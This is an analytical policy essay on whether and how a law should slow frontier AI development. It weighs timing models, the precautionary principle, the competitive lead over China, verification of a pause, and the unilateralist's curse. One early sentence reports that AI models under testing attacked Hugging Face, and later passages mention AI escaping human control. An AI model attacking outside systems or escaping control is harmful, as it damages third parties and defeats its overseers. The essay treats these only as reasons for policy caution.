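Fisher and Hanemann discuss a similar problem with oil off the coast of California. Nobody can know whether the seabed holds enough oil to be worth extracting until someone drills, so some development has to come before the knowledge. They call this dependent learning. Biologists, by contrast, can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without cutting it down. Even dependent learning may require only a little development. An oil company can drill one exploratory well without developing the whole field.

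The AI equivalent of an exploratory well would be to train a stronger model and study it in a sealed laboratory before using it for anything else. Amodei's waiting rule would allow this, but the training pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not. However, a model under study can still cause harm outside the laboratory, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

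In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall", a burst of progress in safety research once researchers have the actual system they are worried about. He assumes that this progress would be very rapid for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that. He therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He also warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have been useful.

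The windfall is an assumption, though researchers have made progress by studying current models, which gives it some support. The plan also requires every leading developer to stop when it has its most valuable product and competition makes stopping hardest. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning therefore has a reason to want a law ready in advance, even if it restricts nobody today.

### How large the danger is

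The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. In his model, society should keep running it as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He puts this value at about 6 for an average American, because official figures imply that a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000.

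If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the ratio is 10 and society should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5 and society should shut it down at once. Jones says he made up both figures, and expert opinion covers a wider range than 1% to 2%.

At a 1% annual risk of extinction, the best time to stop depends on how much people value getting richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones finds the second assumption more plausible, since under the first, society would accept almost certain extinction for a chance at unlimited wealth.

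*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a cautious answer without assuming human extinction. In its model, a new technology spreads through the economy one industry at a time. The main example assumes a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. A disaster does damage worth between one and five times the output of each industry using the technology, and half of those industries can't go back to their old technology. As years pass without a disaster, society uses Bayes' rule to lower its estimate of the chance that one is still to come, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

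The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Under this policy, if the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, every industry would be using it after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption would take almost 60 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume damage grows with the technology's capability. In an industry where the damage would be three times its output, being stuck with the technology after an immediate disaster would cost the equivalent of 193 years of the industry's present output at 2.6% growth, and 1,050 years' worth at 3.8%. But a short delay costs relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output,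 so faster growth favours faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman studied when industries should start using a technology, so their figures of 40 or 60 years don't show how long a ban on training should last. Their results instead support keeping AI out of the industries where it could do the most harm until it has a good record elsewhere. They assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. But they acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would make limited experiments more attractive.

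### How fast the danger falls

Jones's model leaves out the main argument for a delay, that safety work might lower the risk, though he acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses, and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

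In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long to wait before building superintelligence. His basic model assumes that everyone alive has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. A successful superintelligence would let them live for about 1,400 more years on average, while a failed one would kill them all. Each year of safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining chance of failure. The table gives some of the best waiting times from the paper.

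| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. If it doesn't fall at all, waiting only lets more people die before the launch, so the best option in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. This last result is sensitive to how people value future years. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best option in the same case is never to launch.

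In the model's case with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses an 80% chance of surviving the launch, which is a loss equivalent to 2 points of risk. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best wait is short.

However, the assumed death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they would be. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population, but his model assumes that 2.5% die each year. He gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly over an average remaining life of 40 years, although most people alive today will die in the later part of that period. At the actual rate, the first year of waiting would still remove 2 points of risk, while the loss from deaths during the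 wait would be only about 0.6 points. The best wait would then be several years instead of eight months.

A fixed waiting time is also a poor policy if researchers learn more during the wait. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. He points out that this works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

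Money might buy some of the safety that a delay would provide. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of its scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If more researchers and computers can make AI safe on the present schedule, a slowdown is unnecessary. But money can't replace time when each experiment depends on the results of the last one, or when few people have the right skills.

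The evidence from 2026 supports delays of a few weeks or months to complete a specific task, such as sealing test systems. A delay of several years would be justified only if the risk is high or alignment research keeps making progress for most of that time, and neither is certain.

### Whose deaths count

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease. If success gives people 1,400 more years on average and they have 40 left without it, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

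In Jones's second model, extra life also matters far more than extra wealth. Under his more cautious assumption about income, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% annual growth. Even unlimited wealth would raise this to only 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. Jones explains that extra wealth is worth less to people as they get richer, whereas a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

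Both models consider an AI powerful enough to transform medicine, but a law might delay much smaller advances. Researchers could keep using existing AI to look for drugs, and new drugs would still need clinical trials. If a law delayed AI by six months, and that AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths in that time, about 3 million more people would die. In a population of 8 billion, a law that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.04 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. But if the worst plausible disaster would kill 1 million people, even eliminating that risk would not make up for the 3 million deaths.

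This comparison counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about the billions who might live later has a much stronger reason to avoid extinction. Bostrom made that argument in 2003, when he showed that even a very long delay could be best if it lowered the risk. A LessWrong reply, apparently also by him, says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only existing people and that he wouldn't defend this as the correct view overall. But caring about the future doesn't always favour caution in these models. In one of Jones's calculations, giving the future much more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too.

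The best time for a launch also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with cancer may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy child can wait for a safer system. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65, finds this kind of argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

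### The precautionary principle

Some supporters of a slowdown prefer not to rely on such calculations, because nobody knows the right numbers. They may appeal instead to the *precautionary principle*, which has a weak and a strong form. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. The strong form forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its proponents prove that it is safe.

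The weak form is a reply to people who want proof of a catastrophe before the government acts. Legislators can't use it alone to choose a measure, because they still have to work out whether a slowdown is cost-effective. The strong form supports a general halt, since no developer can yet prove that a much more capable model would be safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every available choice. For example, a regulator that keeps a new medicine off the market until it is certain to be safe protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die without the medicine. If the principle forbids risking deaths from side effects, it should also forbid risking deaths from delay. Similarly, continuing to develop AI might cause a catastrophe, but stopping might leave people to die of diseases that AI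 would have cured, and applying the principle only to the first danger ignores those deaths.

A defender of delay could reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so whoever introduces a new danger should bear the burden of proof. This is a reasonable moral view, but it only gives the deaths from delay less weight, so a long enough delay could still be wrong.

Sunstein did propose a precautionary principle for the worst risks in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). Under it, governments should take unlikely catastrophes seriously and pay for a margin of safety, much as a family buys fire insurance. They should also consider what the precaution costs and what new risks it creates. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, he thinks it may be sensible to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule known as *maximin*.

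In the example with a gain of 100 and a loss of 500, maximin means never going ahead, because the worst outcome is then 0 instead of −500. That gives up an expected gain of 40 if the chance of the loss is 10%, and 94 if it is 1%. The rule also stops helping if delay could itself end in catastrophe, such as a pandemic that better AI could have stopped.

European law includes a form of the precautionary principle, and courts there have had to decide how much evidence it requires. A legislator would have to do more to satisfy Sunstein's version than the strong form. Someone proposing a 90-day delay would have to estimate what would be lost by waiting, explain what researchers could do with the time and say which results would justify ending or extending the delay. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could end even if researchers had learned nothing.

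## Whether a mandated slowdown would backfire

The sixth premise for a general law is that it wouldn't leave the world in more danger, which could happen even if researchers used the delay well. Critics think the law might backfire for four reasons: frontier work could move beyond its reach, progress could jump once the restriction ended, the leading companies could gain a protected market, and officials could abuse the powers needed to enforce it.

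### Development that moves out of reach

If one county bans fireworks, people drive to the next county to buy them. Economists call it *leakage* when a restricted activity moves to places or firms that the restriction does not cover.

Leakage is greatest when one company slows down alone, because all its rivals can carry on. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's November essay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic put off its next training run. A national law would also bind Google, but not foreign developers or American ones too small for it to cover.

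Trump's objection concerns China. According to NPR, he wrote that fears of AI going rogue are overblown and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Amodei accepts part of this objection. He rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat. Whether it does depends on how large its lead is and how much a law would shrink that lead.

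#### The American lead

Amodei wrote in his November essay that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The blogger thezvi thinks the lead is larger, especially if China had to advance the frontier itself instead of following. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

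These judgements can differ because a lead in AI is hard to define. A Chinese model might match an American one on a public test and still be much worse at research. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies use only internally.

#### What a waiting period would cost

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported Amodei's recommendation that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A developer that produces three generations of models a year would lose 180 to 270 days, or about six to nine months, if it could do nothing else during the waits. This is the most it could lose unless the agency extends the waits. Some estimates put the entire American lead at about the same length.

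Work that used to take a year would then take 18 to 21 months. A Chinese developer that kept to the old American pace would erase a six-month lead in 14 to 18 months.

The real loss would be smaller because researchers could spend the wait working with the previous model, preparing data, building computing clusters and doing safety research, and because a minor improvement wouldn't trigger a wait. The table applies the earlier calculation for a single wait to three generations.

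| What the wait holds up | Delay per generation | Delay over three generations | Time for a rival to erase a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work on the next model | 60–90 days | 180–270 days | 14–18 months |
| Use of a model that would double research speed | 30–45 days | 90–135 days | 22–30 months |
| Use of a model that would make research 20% faster | 10–15 days | 30–45 days | 4.6–6.6 years |

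A 12-month lead would last twice as long in each case. Trump's objection is therefore strong against a rule that stops all work for months at a time, but fairly weak against a wait that sets developers back a few weeks a year. The wait sets them back most when AI is speeding up research fastest, which is when both Amodei and Trump think the stakes are highest.

#### A follower that copies

The last column rests on the assumption that the Chinese developer keeps its pace whatever the Americans do. But a follower can copy published methods, learn from a rival's products or steal its secrets, and it has less to copy when the leader slows down.

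Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, put this into a model. The follower's own research proceeds at a speed *a*, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, copying closes 13.4% of the gap each month, and copying at first contributes four times as much to the follower's progress as its own research. If the leader stopped, the follower would catch up in 12 months. If the leader instead slowed by up to 80%, its lead would shrink but it would never lose first place, because the follower's own research supplies only a fifth of the follower's initial progress.

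Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on copying. Gan estimated it from a forecasting group's judgement that catching up would take about 12 months. If China depends mainly on its own research, the United States has less room to slow down.

Gan also found that a slowdown can raise the world's risk even if the leader stays ahead. One of his rules makes researchers use a model from some months earlier, much like Amodei's wait. In a world with only one country, this rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With an unrestrained follower, it raises the chance from 80% to 87%. The rule slows development mostly in the late stages, when models are most dangerous, and by then the follower is close behind and its safety research is weaker.

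This result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If both countries continue to the end, the same rule lowers the risk slightly, from 99% to 97%. Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and a 75% starting risk is very high. Still, the model does illustrate a real problem in designing a slowdown, since one that starts early and supports safety research does much better. When the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety throughout, the risk falls from 80% to 41%.

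#### Export controls

Amodei's main reply to the China objection is to slow China down by other means. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model). His November essay also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip exports.

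Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which would make chips a good point of control. But US export controls on chips have gaps, some of which the government created. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of a more capable Nvidia chip (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). After a visit to China, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argued that the controls have failed (The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously*, 2026). If he is right, a law that relies on them to protect the American lead is riskier than Amodei thinks.

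Protecting secrets may slow a follower as much as restricting chips does. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and cutting either its own research or its copying by 10% adds about 0.6 months. American companies could reduce copying without China's cooperation, and Anthropic used part of its November delay to make its models harder to steal.

#### An agreement with China

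Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze in which the United States and China would both stop training and releasing new models until they could ensure that leading AI can't escape human control. This would remove the largest source of leakage, but each country would have to trust the other to comply or verify that it did.

Amodei wants an international agreement either to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be so limited that a country could survive the other's cheating. AP reported that he ranks the options from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint standards for testing models before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a full pause. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That is plausible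 if both countries slow down, but if only one does, it falls further behind every month.

China has given Amodei little encouragement. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that, before the essay, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt at containment. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei would ask China to slow down while the United States restricts its access to chips, which would keep China in second place.

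Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a pacing deal on those terms, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Thorbecke takes nearly the opposite view and would keep safety talks separate from economic competition. Her approach suits a hotline, which requires little of either country, but it gives China no reason to accept a slowdown while it is behind. A trade threat, however, would confirm the suspicion that safety is a pretext.

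The official talks have modest aims. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 25 September the US and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence that would meet by November, and to a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that they had not settled when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each country would disclose.

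In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, does not quote him on slowing development.

McGuire thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September results. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) likewise wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss.

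An American law could help these talks if it required companies to report serious incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would need to impose this requirement on its own companies before it could warn the other about such incidents. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China could easily adapt its existing system for reviewing AI-generated content to restrict models for safety reasons. China could therefore probably enforce a slowdown at home if it decided that one was in its interest.

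### Progress that jumps when a pause ends

Critics of a pause fear that it could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Chips and research methods could keep improving while a law held back training, and if the law ended, developers could apply all of those improvements at once.

Suppose the stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated. After a year without a new training run, a developer has four times as many chips, and each does the work that 2.8 did before. Its next training run could then be about 11 times as powerful as its last. The table shows how this figure depends on what the law stops.

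| What the law stops for a year | Growth in chips | Growth from better methods | Possible size of the first new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 4 times | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| Training and new chips | None | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Training and research on methods | 4 times | None | 4 times |
| All three | None | None | No larger |

Without a pause, the same growth would be spread over the year. If there were three generations in that time, each would be a little over twice as powerful as the one before. Researchers could study the first two, find new faults and perhaps correct them before the third. After a training pause, developers might go straight from the old model to one 11 times as powerful, with no intermediate models to study.

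The table probably overstates the jump. Researchers often need large training runs to find out whether a new method works, so a ban on such runs would slow their progress. Developers would also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, though they would still want some to serve customers. If the pause doesn't speed up chip purchases or research, a developer that resumes training will only catch up to where it would have been anyway, and safety researchers will have had an extra year to work.

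How much a pause helps depends heavily on what developers do during it. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. If the leading country pauses for 12 months and moves the computing it frees into safety research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If it uses all its computing to serve customers instead, the chance falls only to 71%. A law that stops training without requiring any safety work could therefore lose most of the benefit.

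A law could also prevent the jump by requiring training to restart in stages. For example, it could limit each new run to twice the effective size of the last and require tests before the next. A developer with 11 times its old capacity would need four steps to use all of it. Limiting chips would also reduce the backlog, but it would hurt ordinary users of AI. Limiting research on methods would be the hardest to enforce because researchers can come up with ideas anywhere.

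Amodei's waiting period mostly avoids the problem because it wouldn't stop training.

#### A treaty that gets harder to keep

Growing capacity is a more serious problem for an international pause. In Gan's model, the United States and China both stop when China is six months behind. If China secretly resumed development on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the United States stopped. If it waited a year, its larger stock of chips would shorten that to 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, to 5.7 months. The longer China waited, the less time the United States would have to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries would stay the same.

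Gan calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating. He assumes that a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both countries keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if both race. If a cheating country is caught in time, the other restarts its programme and both race. Cheating is therefore no better than compliance if the chance of getting caught in time is at least about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

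Inspectors with only 5.7 months to catch a cheat have to work about twice as intensively as inspectors with 12 months to have the same chance of success, and that costs more. With Gan's chosen numbers, the countries would no longer be willing to pay for enough inspection after about 19 months. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. If the countries needed two months to restart after an alarm, it would last only 11 months.

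These dates come from invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts. But the problem applies to any long pause in which chips accumulate. In the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, including a five-year pause in frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a delay that could last decades. Agreements that long would have to limit the growth of computing power, make inspection much cheaper, or give countries more reason to comply.

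Gan's model suggests one such reason. If the agreement also requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research and lets each verify the other's, keeping to the agreement becomes safer and therefore more valuable. In the model, it then lasts about 25 months instead of 19.

### Protection for the companies already ahead

Smaller firms fear that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commissioner, told NPR that rivals that can't compete on quality have to sell themselves to the leader or go out of business. The AI search company Perplexity urged people to be sceptical of companies that ask for rules protecting their market position.

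Whether they are right depends on what the law restricts. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and consider three designs.

A ban on all new training would preserve the ranking of developers, so the follower would still be six months behind when the ban ended. It could compete on price or build better products around its old model, but customers who wanted the most capable model would have to buy the leader's. This is the freeze that Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models described. If the ban lasted several years, the follower might go out of business before it ended.

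A ceiling on capability would instead erode the leader's advantage. The leader would have to stop at the ceiling, and a follower six months behind would catch up in six months. They would then sell equally capable models and have to compete on price, so a company that lobbied for a ceiling would be giving up its lead. Testing costs could still burden the follower more, because a test that a trillion-dollar company can easily afford might be expensive for a new one.

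An equal waiting period would delay both the leading company and the follower. In the worst case, 60-day waits would cut their speed by a third, so the follower would need nine months to do what used to take six. The leader's advantage in capability would not grow, but it would last longer. A follower that learned by copying could still narrow the gap.

Legislators could avoid this effect by applying the wait only to models that advance the frontier. A follower could then use its new models immediately until it caught up with the leader. If the law compared each model with the same company's previous one, a company six months behind would have to wait even though its model posed no new danger. Under Amodei's outline, an agency would decide which comparison to use.

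Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects even to rules that cover only the frontier, because companies with large legal teams would write them and keep others out. Such rules would spare his own company for now. But they could make it too expensive for a smaller developer to reach the frontier, so legislators should keep the fixed costs of compliance low or have the government pay for some of the tests.

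Letting followers catch up also creates a safety risk, because several equally capable companies would be ready to race once a ceiling is lifted. In the race models discussed earlier, close races are more dangerous. A law that preserved the leader's margin would give that company more room to be careful, but also more market power. Better drafting can't entirely remove this conflict between safety and competition policy.

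Countries, like companies, face a choice between a freeze and a shared ceiling. A freeze would keep China in second place permanently. Goldstein and Salib think China will reject that, for the same reason smaller companies give for rejecting a freeze. A shared ceiling would be fairer to China because it would let China catch up, but the United States would lose its lead. Gomez of Cohere similarly complains that a few laboratories in one country would set limits for everyone else.

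### Powers that officials could abuse

Officials could enforce a mandated slowdown only if they could find out what developers are doing. For a limit on training, they would need to know who has large numbers of chips and what those chips are running. For a waiting period, they would also need access to research records.

Le Pogam considers the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that the essay covers control of AI at length but not control of the officials who could shut it down. That concern is fair for any regulator with this much power. An official could delay a company that criticised the president and approve a friendly one, inspectors could pass on trade secrets, and a later government could use the records to identify who was running politically unwelcome models. If the law exempted the armed forces, the government might end up with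 the only frontier models.

MacCarthy argues, however, that the United States already has de facto licensing even without a new law, because officials use export controls to decide which models the public may use. A statute that defined when officials may intervene and gave companies a right to appeal could restrict officials more than the current arrangement does. But Congress might add new powers without limiting the existing ones.

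MacCarthy describes a content-review system in China that shows how easily such powers can change purpose. If officials can adapt a system for controlling speech to control dangerous models, they can also do the reverse. An American inspector authorized to examine a model for hacking ability might later be told to examine its political answers.

#### Limits on enforcement

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, but they may keep renewing it. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations, was due to expire in 2005, but Congress renewed it repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section didn't authorise this, and Congress ended the bulk collection the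 same year. The section lapsed in 2020.

The expiry date did eventually work, but it was weak while the public didn't know what the government was doing. An AI law could require the agency to publish its orders and, before Congress votes on renewal, explain what the delay has achieved. Expiry also has a particular drawback for a slowdown, because a developer that knows a training ban will end in a year can stockpile chips and wait. A short ban therefore needs a staged restart more than an indefinite one does.

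A law that covers only frontier developers would limit both how many people the government watches and what it learns about them. A handful of companies train frontier models, so inspectors would not need to search ordinary businesses or personal computers. To enforce a compute limit, they could count chips and check the size of each training run without reading the company's research or its customers' conversations. A rule on internal use would require closer inspection, but Congress could have an independent evaluator hold the information collected and show officials only what they need to prove a breach.

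But a law that covers few companies is easier to escape. As methods improve, smaller firms will be able to train models that now take the resources of Anthropic or OpenAI. Legislators will then have to either let dangerous work move to those firms or extend inspection to many more people. A short slowdown might end before this choice became urgent, but under a permanent ban legislators would eventually have to make it.

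Judicial review lets a company appeal to someone other than the regulator. It works best if the judge can examine the evidence and act before the restriction does lasting damage. The FRONTIER Act delays most court challenges for six weeks. That may be reasonable if a model is about to escape, but it also gives a vindictive official time to hurt a company. A judge could instead review an order within a few days while it remained in force, and hear classified evidence in private if necessary.

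### Which objections a better law could answer

Leakage is mainly an objection to a national slowdown. It is a strong reason not to stop for longer than the American lead lasts, but it gives little reason to reject a delay of a few weeks a year. A verified agreement with China would solve most of the problem, though developers in other countries, such as Bellamy's institute and Cohere, would also have to be covered. Nothing in the current talks suggests that such an agreement is close.

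The risks that progress would jump after a slowdown and that the law would protect leading companies are mainly objections to a badly designed law. A staged restart and mandatory safety work would make the jump less dangerous, and a rule that applied only to frontier models would let other companies catch up. Even so, a long pause would need controls on chips, or cheating would get easier over time.

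The objection about state power is the only one that applies to any slowdown with real enforcement. Good design can reduce the problem, but an international agreement might make it worse, because foreign inspectors would need access too. Gan cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, which found that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

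These objections make it hard for legislators to choose between the two simplest rules, a ban on large training runs and a short waiting period. The ban is relatively easy to check by tracking chips, but it risks a large jump in capabilities afterwards, locks in the ranking of companies and could use up the American lead. The waiting period does much less of this damage, but enforcing it requires close monitoring of how companies use their own models. For a country acting alone, the waiting period is the safer first step, provided it has an expiry date and someone checks whether it is producing any safety research.

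## Whose judgement of the risk a law should rest on

Even a short waiting period requires someone to decide which models are dangerous enough to trigger it. Amodei and Zuckerberg both see evidence that outsiders don't, and they disagree about the danger. The seventh premise for a general law is that a public authority can establish the risk well enough to bind people who disagree. Congress could instead defer to a single developer's judgement, either by letting any developer go ahead if it thinks it is safe to proceed, which is roughly the situation today, or by stopping all developers as soon as one is alarmed. A simple model shows why both rules go wrong.

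### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five firms could each release the same technology, and a single release would be enough to affect everyone. All five want only what is best for the public. The release would do harm, with a value of −1, but no firm knows this. Each relies on its own estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A firm releases the technology if its estimate is positive.

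Each firm makes this mistake 16% of the time, which is how often its error is greater than 1. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one firm releases the technology 58% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several parties can act on its own estimate, somebody acts too often. The winner of an auction may similarly have paid too much, because all the other bidders valued the item less, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

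Australia's wild rabbits are a historical example. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one person to do so. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse arises in the model even though the firms are neither greedy nor careless, so it would remain even if developers stopped racing. However, 58% is not an estimate of anything in the AI industry. The model assumes that the technology does the same harm whoever releases it, but a careful developer might make its version safer.

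Now suppose the release would do good, with a value of +1, and any one firm can stop all five by raising an alarm. Each firm wrongly thinks the release harmful 16% of the time, so at least one of them stops it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and compare it to the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A law that halted everyone whenever Anthropic became worried would be open to the same error as a rule that lets the most confident firm proceed. If three of the five firms had to agree, the error rate would be only 3%, whether the release was good or harmful.

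### Why a vote among developers is not enough

The table shows how often a harmful release worth −1 would go ahead under different rules. In the last column, half the variance in each firm's error comes from a source all five share, such as a faulty test.

| Who decides | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% |
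| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 10% |

Shared evidence makes it less likely that one firm will be wrong on its own, but more likely that most firms will be wrong together. If the firms had exactly the same evidence, every figure would be 16%, because five identical estimates are no better than one. AI developers read the same research, hire one another's staff and sometimes use the same testing contractors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same is true of the agreement among the July letter's signers, who worked for a few companies and had often seen the same results.

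A majority vote among firms can't correct a bias they all share. If a release has a true value of −1, and all five firms profit from it and overestimate its value by 1, their estimates centre on 0. Each firm then favours the harmful release half the time, and so does the majority.

Developers may also be a skewed group of voters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never prepared for it. A researcher who considered frontier AI too dangerous to build probably doesn't run a frontier developer. They also suggest that everyone affected might deserve a vote, but they don't settle the question.

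Firms could correct for the curse without voting. If four of them know they are in this situation, and harmful and beneficial releases are equally likely beforehand, each should release only if its estimate is above 1 rather than 0. This reduces the chance of a release worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while one worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse doesn't afflict every kind of agent. But each firm would have to care about the public as much as about itself, know roughly how many others could act, and trust them to be equally cautious, and a legislator can't count on all of that.

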